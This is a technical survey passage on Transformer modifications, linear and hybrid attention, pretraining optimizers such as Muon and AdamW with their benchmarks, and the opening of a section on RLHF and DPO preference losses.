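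Here $d$ is the length of the keys. The fraction is the softmax, which turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 0, and their values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. The weights are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the output is 10.8. Because the exponential exaggerates differences between scores, the output can depend almost entirely on one relevant token.

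Attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so the thousandth token needs a thousand comparisons. A text of $T$ tokens needs $T(T+1)/2$ comparisons, or about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 2 million for 2,000, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. While generating text, the model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, called the KV cache.

### More than 40 changes in one codebase

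By 2021, few of the published modifications to the Transformer had come into wide use. To find out why, Narang, Fedus and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 of them in one codebase (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). They kept the training settings almost entirely fixed, and usually kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation close to that of their 223-million-parameter baseline. They tested the pretrained models on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and also trained each design to translate English into German.

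Most of the modifications did not meaningfully help. The successful ones were mainly small changes, designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly, and methods that originated in the same codebase. One small change, the SwiGLU component, lowered the loss early in training from 2.182 to 2.127. The standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.005. SwiGLU also raised the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, from 71.7 to 76.0.

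The SuperGLUE scores are harder to interpret because each comes from a single full training run. A model with the GeLU activation function finished pretraining with the same loss as the baseline but scored 4.1 points higher on SuperGLUE. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of that gap is chance.

Narang and colleagues also considered whether fixed settings had put the new methods at a disadvantage. They tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and only two improved on its original result. The better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, closing about 60 percent of the gap to the baseline. They argued that a useful change should work without special tuning, and that if settings were the main problem, the shared settings would have happened to suit at least a few methods. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check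 the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

Two of the successful changes, SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalisation called RMSNorm, later became part of the standard design in Llama and similar models. Small improvements did accumulate in this case, and later modifications had to beat a stronger baseline.

### Twenty configurations at a larger scale

The comparison that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026 repeated the exercise with newer modifications. They trained all 20 configurations, including the baseline, with 1.2 billion parameters, and 13 of them again with 3 billion. Their 12 tests include common-sense questions and reading comprehension. The table shows some of the differences in average accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points:

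| Modification | What it changes | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets low attention weights to zero | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Moves some normalisation steps | +0.7 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalises queries and keys | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Also changes the activation function | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| LayerScale | Scales each layer's output by learned factors | −0.9 | not tested |
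| HyperConnections | Adds a second path between layers | −2.0 | diverged |
| AttnRes | Uses attention to combine earlier layers' outputs | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores with text length | −6.2 | diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Replaces the softmax with a sigmoid | −16.1 | −18.0 |

Only Softpick and HybridNorm passed the Bonferroni-corrected test at 1.2 billion parameters, and of these, only Softpick also trained stably at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues concluded that most modifications still do not transfer.

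The results for sigmoid attention also show why the choice of metric matters. Its loss on held-out text was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, yet its average accuracy was 16 points lower. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42 percent to almost zero. The loss is an average over all tokens, so failing on the few that depend on finding a specific earlier word may barely raise it.

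The size of the drop is uncertain because the published figures conflict. Zhao and colleagues report losses of 3 to 8 points on the other 11 tasks. Combined with the loss on LAMBADA, these would lower the average by at most 11 points. For SSMax, they report losses of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every task, which are hard to reconcile with an average loss of 6.2 points.

### How strong the evidence for the winners is

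Zhao and colleagues calculated their p-values by dividing each method's gain by their noise estimate of 0.21 points, as if that estimate were exact. It came from only three baseline runs, so the true value could easily be twice as large. Their main text and appendix are also inconsistent about whether the seeds changed the order of the training data. If the seeds did not, the estimate leaves out the noise from data order.

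Softpick was one of only two modifications with three runs at 1.2 billion parameters. A test that compares these with the three baseline runs, allowing for uncertainty in both spreads, gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by 19, the number of modifications, raises this to about 0.10, so Softpick's result is no longer significant. HybridNorm had one run at this size, and its p-value is about 0.11 even before correction in a test that allows for the uncertain noise level. The losses for sigmoid attention, SSMax and AttnRes are large enough to remain significant after correction.

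Softpick's gain may still be real. If the baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm vary equally between seeds, one can estimate the noise from all nine of their runs. Softpick's p-value then falls to about 0.0006, or 0.01 after correction. Zhao and colleagues picked Softpick for more runs because it had done well, but the two extra runs averaged 49.2 percent, the same as the first, so the gain probably was not just luck in the first run.

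At 3 billion parameters, the modifications did better than the overall conclusion suggests. All seven promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They were all compared with the same baseline run, so if that run was unlucky, all seven would look good. But if the noise is similar to that at 1.2 billion parameters, bad luck is unlikely to explain gains of more than a point. Some of these changes probably help at this size, although one run of each is not enough to tell which is best.

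### Different formulas under the same names

Some of the methods that Zhao and colleagues tested also differ from the published versions. Their Softpick subtracts $1/n$ from each softmax weight, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and replaces negative results with zero. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, had defined it differently. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the weight of token $i$ is

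$$\frac{\max(e^{x_i} - 1,\ 0)}{\sum_j |e^{x_j} - 1|}$$

For two tokens that score 2 and 1, softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The formula published by Zuhri and colleagues gives 0.79 and 0.21, and the version by Zhao and colleagues gives 0.23 and 0. Zuhri and colleagues found that their formula matched softmax at 340 million parameters but did worse on every test at 1.8 billion. On LAMBADA, for example, its accuracy was 43.5 percent, compared with 49.4 percent for softmax. The version by Zhao and colleagues, which was the most successful modification at 1.2 billion parameters, was therefore a new method, and its result does not confirm the published one.

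The difference may explain much of sigmoid attention's failure. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a token with score $x$ the weight $\text{sigmoid}(x - \log n)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. With 1,024 tokens, a score of 0 gives a weight of about 0.001, and a score of 10 gives 0.96. Zhao and colleagues instead used $\text{sigmoid}(x + b)/n$, with $b$ starting at zero and changing during training. In a text of the same length, no weight can exceed $1/1024$, however well a token matches. The network would have to learn to amplify the output about a thousandfold to pass on a single token's value at full strength, which could make a test like LAMBADA very hard.

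Ramapuram and colleagues got much better results with their own version of sigmoid attention. At 1 billion parameters, it averaged 49.5 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 49.4 for softmax. When they doubled the text length to 4,096 tokens, sigmoid attention fell a point behind softmax, but an extra normalisation layer fixed this. With that layer in both models, sigmoid attention scored 59.6 percent at 7 billion parameters and softmax scored 59.0.

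These results support the objection that an untuned, shared recipe underrates methods that need their own settings. LayerScale's learned factors start at 0.0001, so each layer contributes almost nothing at first, and its inventors had tuned the training recipe to suit it. The reported gains from HyperConnections came from much larger networks, and Zhao and colleagues left out part of the method because their code could not support it. A poor result under shared settings is therefore weak evidence that a method would fail in the setup its inventors recommend.

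### Attention as a running sum

Linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces the cost of attention by removing the softmax. In its simplest form, the output is

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_t$$

The sum in the large brackets does not depend on the query. The model can therefore keep it as a matrix $S_t$ and update it once per token:

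$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

Each new token now takes the same amount of work, however long the text is. Attention layers usually contain several parallel heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. If each key and value in a head has 128 numbers, a typical size according to *What Broke & Why*, $S_t$ has 16,384 numbers. Softmax attention stores 256 numbers per token in such a head, so after 4,096 tokens it needs 64 times as much memory as linear attention.

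The drawback is that values stored in the same matrix can interfere. Suppose the memory holds the value 5 under the key $(1, 0)$ and the value 7 under the key $(0, 1)$, so that $S = (5, 7)$. The next token has the key $(1, 0)$ again, but its value is 9. The main variants of linear attention handle this differently (the examples use $\gamma_t = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = 1$):

| Rule | $S_t$ | Result | Models |
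|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | (14, 7) | Linear attention |
| Decay or gate | $\gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | (11.5, 3.5) | RetNet, GLA, Mamba-2 |
| Delta rule | $S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1} k_t) k_t^\top$ | (9, 7) | DeltaNet |
| Gated delta rule | $\gamma_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - \gamma_t S_{t-1} k_t) k_t^\top$ | (9, 3.5) | Gated DeltaNet |

With the plain sum, a query of $(1, 0)$ returns 14, the sum of the old value, 5, and the new value, 9. Decay shrinks everything in the memory at each step, so recent tokens have more weight. If the model calculates the decay factor $\gamma_t$ from the current token instead of using a constant, the factor is a gate, and the model can learn when to forget. The delta rule looks up the memory's current value for the new key and adds only the difference between that value and the new one. This replaces 5 with 9 and leaves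 the 7 unchanged. Gated DeltaNet can use both gating and the delta rule, and Kimi Delta Attention extends it with separate gates for different parts of the memory.

### One formula for many names

Researchers developed these layers separately, in different notations. State space models, for example, grew out of work on continuous signals. Dao and Gu examined how they relate to attention in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024). A state space model updates its memory $h$ by

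$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

If $a_t$ is a single number, this is linear attention with a gate. $B_t$ is the key, $x_t$ the value and $C_t$ the query.

Dao and Gu also showed that the same output can be computed by comparing all pairs of tokens, as in ordinary attention but without the softmax, and multiplying each comparison by the product of the gates between the two tokens. If every gate is 0.5, the comparison with a token three positions back is multiplied by one eighth. They call this equivalence state space duality. Updating the memory step by step takes less computation for long texts, while comparing pairs makes better use of chips built for matrix multiplication. Dao and Gu combined the two in Mamba-2, whose layer is two to eight times as fast as the earlier Mamba implementation and allows a much larger memory.

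Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, cover more methods with one formula. They treat the memory as a small model that learns, while the network processes a text, to predict each value from its key. For a linear memory, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i\, \lVert v_i - S k_i \rVert^2$$

Linear attention takes one gradient descent step on this loss, starting from an empty memory and weighting all tokens equally. Decay and gating reduce the weights $w_i$ of older tokens. The delta rule takes one gradient step on the newest token's error, with $\beta_t$ as the learning rate. Softmax attention also solves a regression problem, but it keeps all the examples and averages those whose keys are most similar to the query.

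This analysis shows which choices separate the methods and why some of these choices matter, whereas the algebra for Swish and the Sigmoid-weighted Linear Unit showed that those two methods were equal. The plain sum ignores overlap between keys, so it recalls every value perfectly only if the keys have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. At most 128 keys with 128 numbers each can meet this condition. The regression view also suggests new variants. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), for instance, replaces the single linear regression with a mixture of several.

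### How much a fixed-size memory can recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured the effect of interference in language models in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained softmax attention and four linear variants in otherwise identical models of about 340 million parameters. On most tokens, the linear models' losses were within 0.04 of softmax's. Their losses were 0.12 to 0.22 higher on tokens that completed a rare pair already seen in the same text. The gap grew to between 0.52 and 0.85 when a rare token followed the same token as before and had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier.

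None of the four variants, including Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, closed this gap. Rare repeated pairs made up 1.7 percent of tokens, so the average loss barely reflects the gap. Many benchmarks can also fail to reveal it. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) notes that attention restricted to the last 64 tokens does well on many of them but poorly on tests of recall.

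Memory size limits recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested models on an artificial task of remembering arbitrary pairs and found that a memory of $S$ numbers could hold about $S/32$ pairs. Quadrupling the memory roughly quadrupled the number of pairs it held, while the number of parameters made little difference. A single DeltaNet layer, with as much memory as a layer in their language models, recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. That is several times the limit for perfect recall, probably because the right answer only has to score higher than the alternatives.

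The language models used this capacity poorly. When copying a passage of 2,048 tokens, an ordinary DeltaNet model predicted 56 percent of the tokens correctly, compared with 95.4 percent for softmax. After training on copying, the DeltaNet model reached 99.8 percent on passages twice as long, but it became much worse at predicting text that had no earlier copy in the context.

Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore tried a milder change during the last fifth of training, repeating some sentences and giving extra weight to tokens that earlier text helps to predict. With this change, linear attention matched an ordinarily trained softmax model on distant repeated pairs, though its general prediction got slightly worse. This shows that much of the gap came from how researchers had trained linear attention. It doesn't establish that the two designs are equal under equal training, because the same changes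 also helped softmax models. Linear attention also has a fixed-size memory, which will run out of room if the text is long enough.

### What recent models use

Several recent open models combine both kinds of attention. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer, so the KV cache grows in only a quarter of its layers. Falcon-H1 runs attention and a state space model in parallel within each block, and Jamba, an earlier hybrid, alternates between them.

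Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what the KV cache and the fixed-size memory each contribute in small versions of Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. They let a model read a prompt, erased one of the two, and then asked a question. With only the KV cache, the models kept 64 to 98 percent of their accuracy at looking up items from the prompt. With only the fixed-size memory, they could not look up any. When following an instruction to answer in a particular language, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy with only the fixed-size memory and about 1 percent with only the KV cache.

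Some of these failures could occur because the model was never trained with half of its memory erased. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the KV cache from one prompt with the fixed-size memory from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer used the fact from the first prompt and the language from the second. Since purely linear models can recall some items, hybrids seem to learn to use the softmax layers for exact lookup.

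This division of labour makes recall depend on a few layers. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) warns that further training on step-by-step reasoning can damage a hybrid's long-range recall, and recommends preserving the behaviour of its softmax layers. The linear layers may still contribute to lookup indirectly. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), they help build the queries that the softmax layers use to search the text.

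## Optimizers for language models, 2023 to 2026

Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, made up more than 95 percent of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3. A faster optimizer could save a developer a lot of money, and from 2023 on researchers published many optimizers that they said were much faster than AdamW. Wen and colleagues list claimed speedups of 1.4 times for SOAP, 2 times for Sophia, Muon, MARS and five others, and 3 times for DION. Researchers also found Lion through an automated search over update rules and reported that it beat Adam on a wide range of tasks.

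### Entry-wise and matrix methods

Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, grids of numbers that turn a layer's inputs into its outputs. AdamW treats each matrix as a list of separate entries and scales the update to each entry according to the size of its recent gradients. Lion, Sophia and MARS also work entry by entry. Lion uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, so every entry moves by the same amount. Sophia replaces AdamW's average of squared gradients with an estimate of the loss's curvature. MARS adjusts the gradient by adding a multiple of its latest change, then takes an AdamW step.

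Matrix methods such as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon multiply the gradient by whole matrices, which is called matrix preconditioning. The update to one entry then depends on the others in its row and column. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the gradient

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $G$ by the input $(1, 1)$ gives $(9, 9)$, and multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(1, -1)$. A gradient descent step therefore changes the layer's response to the first input nine times as much as its response to the second. AdamW's first step divides each entry by its absolute value, which leaves a matrix of ones. That step changes the response to $(1, 1)$ but not to $(1, -1)$. Muon's step approximates the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which would change both responses equally.

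### Muon's update

The factors 9 and 1 are the singular values of $G$. Any matrix can be written as $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect, and $\Sigma$ scales by the singular values. Muon is designed to keep $U$ and $V$ and set every singular value to 1, which gives $UV^\top$.

It starts with momentum, the same running average of gradients that Adam keeps, here written as a matrix $M_t$. Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications, called Newton-Schulz steps. It divides $M_t$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, calls the result $X$, and then repeats this replacement, usually five times:

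$$X \leftarrow aX + b(XX^\top)X + c(XX^\top)^2X$$

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, use $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. Each replacement leaves $U$ and $V$ alone and turns a singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. In the example, the division turns 9 and 1 into 0.994 and 0.110. The smaller value then goes through 0.374, 1.053, 0.682 and 1.134 to 0.753, while the larger one ends at 0.703. The result is

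$$O_t \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.73 & -0.02 \\ -0.02 & 0.73 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is almost a multiple of the identity. These coefficients raise small singular values quickly, by a factor of about 3.4 per step, but the values never settle exactly on 1.

Finally, Muon rescales the result and applies weight decay as AdamW does. In a common version, the update for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns is

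$$W_t = (1 - \eta\lambda) W_{t-1} - 0.2\,\eta \sqrt{\max(m, n)}\; O_t$$

The entries of $UV^\top$ get smaller as the matrix grows. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, their typical size is 1/64. Multiplying by the square root brings this to 1, and the factor 0.2 then makes the update about as large as AdamW's, so a learning rate chosen for AdamW is a reasonable starting point. Developers usually apply Muon only to the matrices inside the layers and keep AdamW for everything else, such as the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors.

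The matrix methods are closely related. SOAP rotates the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, takes an Adam step there and rotates the result back. Khona, Vavre and colleagues point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) that Shampoo without its running averages gives exactly $UV^\top$. For a matrix with a single entry, $UV^\top$ is the sign of that entry, so in that case Muon behaves much like Lion. The *OmniOpt* survey by Li and colleagues divides an optimizer's update into five stages and finds that most of the more than 100 published methods change only one or two of them.

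Khona and colleagues name ten variants of Muon, including Muon+, Muon++, AdaMuon and NorMuon. *Distance-Aware Muon* (2026) tested three versions that adjust their own step size. One of them, DA-Muon, performed slightly worse than plain Muon with a tuned learning rate.

### How much of the speedup survived tuning

Wen and colleagues posted their benchmark in September 2025 and revised it in October 2026. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from 1 to 8 times what the influential 2022 Chinchilla study recommended, which was about 20 tokens per parameter.

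They tuned each optimizer by coordinate descent, changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until no change did. In one AdamW search, a longer warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch then lowered it to 3.263. For the largest models, where such a search would take too much compute, they predicted the best settings from those of the smaller models. A full search with AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the predicted settings.

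Speedup here means the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the new optimizer needs. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens and the new optimizer needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3. No method tested exceeded 1.4. The entry-wise methods averaged less than 1.2, and the matrix methods, despite their different formulas, all had speedups of about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters. Muon was the best matrix method with little data, but two other matrix methods, SOAP and Kron, overtook it at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio.

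At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1. NAdamW, which adds AdamW's weight decay to the 2016 variant NAdam, did about as well, so the matrix methods no longer had a clear lead over the best entry-wise method. The lower loss also did not lead to higher average scores on ten language tests, where AdamW averaged 67.2 percent, Muon 67.0 and NAdamW 66.7.

Much of the gap between claimed and measured speedups came from comparing new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many papers copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and a better learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast. Sophia's inventors did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below half a billion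 parameters. SOAP's inventors tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Papers still claim large savings in computation. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that AdamW needs 1.55 times as much computation as Muon to reach a given loss, and 2.01 times as much as the paper's own variant of Muon.

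### A second benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison at almost the same time. They trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, performed best overall. On the largest models, AdEMAMix and MARS beat Muon and SOAP by a noticeable margin. Wen and colleagues had not tested AdEMAMix, but they had found MARS slower than the matrix methods.

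Wen and colleagues suspect that their results differ from those of Semenov and colleagues because of batch size, the amount of text used to compute each gradient. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS both reduce noise, so small batches would help them. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of roughly 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. But this explanation doesn't fit MARS well, because Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew.

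Tuning is the more plausible cause of the disagreement over the 720-million-parameter models, which were trained with batches of a million tokens. Semenov and colleagues carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models, and for some optimizers did not retune them. Wen and colleagues searched again at 520 million parameters and found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked better. They also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the embeddings. They describe their investigation as initial, so neither cause is established.

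*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) provides direct evidence that batch size can change how optimizers rank. Dang, Wen and Malladi trained a small language model on about 1.7 billion tokens with each of five optimizers, which they retuned at every batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch. At 2 million it fell to third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Muon and Shampoo also swapped places, but the difference in loss was less than 0.004 each way, which is close to the precision of the tuning.

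Their explanation is that preconditioning speeds up progress in directions where the loss is nearly flat but also amplifies the gradient noise there. Larger batches have less noise, so they allow stronger preconditioning. They proved that such a reversal can happen on a two-parameter problem between plain gradient descent and Newton's method, a classical preconditioned method, even when both are optimally tuned.

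### One setting for nine tasks

AlgoPerf is a public competition that measures how long a training method takes to reach a fixed score on fixed hardware. The results of its first round were announced in August 2024. Distributed Shampoo won the track that allowed tuning for each task. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages past parameter values instead of lowering the learning rate over time, won the track that did not allow such tuning.

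*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a new round of the track without tuning. Each of the 13 submissions had to use the same settings, apart from batch size, on all nine tasks, which included language modelling, translation, speech recognition and reconstructing medical scans. Schedule-Free AdamW won again but reached the target on only six tasks.

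The second-place submission was nominally AdEMAMix. Its settings gradually introduced the slow average, the feature that distinguishes AdEMAMix from AdamW, over 500,000 steps. The tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average was almost never active. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the submission as a very well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slow average came twelfth. It was fast on language modelling, where Semenov and colleagues had also found AdEMAMix strong, but did badly on other tasks.

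Two implementations of Muon came sixth and tenth, and most of the difference between their scores came from their hyperparameters. A method that narrowly misses a target gets no credit for that task, so Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried easier targets. When they relaxed every target by 12 percent (allowing an image classifier an error rate of 25.3 percent instead of 22.6), the better Muon submission rose to first place. But relaxing every target by the same percentage makes some tasks far easier than others. With a 10 percent relaxation, the baseline needed 5 percent of its usual time on one task and 75 percent on another.

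A separate experiment tested 100 settings each for Muon and NAdamW on nine tasks and measured how fast each reached the target relative to the time limit. With the best setting for each task, Muon averaged 1.97 times the speed needed to meet the limit, and NAdamW averaged 1.51. With one setting for all nine tasks, NAdamW was slightly faster, at 0.99 compared with 0.93 for Muon. So Muon seems to be the better choice only for someone who can tune it for each task.

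### Diffusion models

Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, tested seven optimizers on diffusion models for text, molecules and images. They gave each optimizer the same number of tuning trials on a given task, then trained it with three seeds. Some of the mean results are below. Lower is better in every column, and perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts each token:

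| Optimizer | Wikipedia text (bits per character) | Molecules (perplexity) | News sentences (perplexity) | Faces (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.815 | 2.072 | 68.2 | 6.9 |
| Muon | 1.813 | 2.069 | 61.6 | 8.6 |
| SOAP | 1.807 | 2.066 | 69.5 | 10.5 |
| MARS-M (MARS with Muon) | 1.807 | 2.076 | 62.2 | 6.3 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 1.919 | 2.085 | 101.5 | 15.3 |

On Wikipedia text and faces, no optimizer beat AdamW by more than chance could explain. On molecules, three beat it, but by less than 0.3 percent. The gains were large only on news sentences, where the runs had just 3 percent of the usual number of steps. Schedule-Free AdamW, the winner of AlgoPerf, was the worst of the seven on three tasks. On news sentences, only Lion did worse, because two of Lion's three runs broke down.

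In the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks, most tuned optimizers within a family performed fairly similarly on language models. The matrix family had a real but modest lead over AdamW per token, and the ranking of optimizers depended on batch size, the amount of data, the task and the tuning rules. Schmidt and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about entry-wise optimizers in 2020, but they had found no lead as consistent as that of the matrix methods.

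### Tokens or hours

An optimizer that does better on the same number of tokens can do worse in the same amount of training time. Akhtar and colleagues trained language models of 18 and 34 million parameters on a single graphics processor. When both optimizers had the same data, Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW with every random seed. But Muon's own computation took up more than half of the training time, compared with 9 percent for AdamW, and AdamW did better when both ran for the same number of hours. Muon was also harder to tune. With one randomly chosen setting, its average loss during training was 13.7 percent higher than with its best setting, compared with 7.5 percent higher for AdamW.

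These figures come from tiny models and a basic implementation. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced the extra time per step to under 10 percent. Larger models can still have this problem. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW per step on image generators of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but that its extra computation cancelled some or all of this advantage when training was measured in hours.

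### Larger models and adoption

Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and predicted that at 7 billion parameters, with the Chinchilla amount of data, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. Experiments on larger models have mostly found the opposite. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. The two largest were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW.

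On the 30-billion-parameter model with equal batch sizes, Muon scored 82.5 percent on mathematics tests and AdamW 79.7, while their coding scores were the same. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used batches twice as large and scored 63.5 percent on coding against AdamW's 59.0, but only 80.8 on mathematics against 84.0. These mixed scores are probably weak evidence about individual skills. Muon and SOAP had a clearer advantage with large batches, as they kept working at up to 100 million tokens per batch, where AdamW got worse. Large batches let a developer spread training over more chips.

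The NVIDIA results do not strictly contradict the prediction, because Khona and colleagues used much larger batches and more data per parameter. They also transferred learning rates by matching the size of the updates instead of tuning each optimizer separately, so their results cannot give a speedup comparable to the 1.1x speedup at 1.2 billion parameters.

Part of the decline in Muon's advantage with model size may also be avoidable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight decay with a rule called Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. With this rule, Muon was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10 percent for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion parameters, it finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose the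 settings for both runs by hand. Kaiyue Wen led both this work and the benchmark that found the decline, so the baseline is at least not obviously weak.

Some leading developers have already switched from AdamW to Muon. Kimi K2 used a variant called MuonClip, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. DeepSeek used AdamW for its V3 model but chose Muon for a successor with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives faster convergence and greater stability as the reasons. DeepSeek kept AdamW for some parts of the model, such as the embeddings, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that it used ten orthogonalization steps instead of the usual five. These runs show that Muon works at the largest scales, but they don't show how AdamW would have performed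 on the same models.

Nearly all of these comparisons judge an optimizer by the loss at the end of pretraining, but developers then train their models further. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after this further training than models pretrained with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon with less data per parameter.

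## Losses for learning from human preferences, 2023 to 2026

A pretrained language model continues text and often fails to follow instructions. Developers usually first train it further with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example responses. Many then train it on preferences, which people give by picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. People often find this easier than providing good examples. Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of loss functions for learning from these preferences, mostly variants of direct preference optimization (DPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts this work by whether it changes the data, the training procedure, the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point, or properties of the output such as its length.

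### How DPO removes the reward model

Before DPO, the standard approach was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

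where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If one response scores 2 points higher than the other, people should prefer it 88 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high scores. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it has seen, so a penalty discourages the language model from moving far from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model it started as. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a response, training maximises

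$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result, that the best possible model under this objective is

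$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

where the normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the exponential turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.8 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.28, gives 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. With $\beta = 4$ the penalty is stronger, and B rises only to 0.29.

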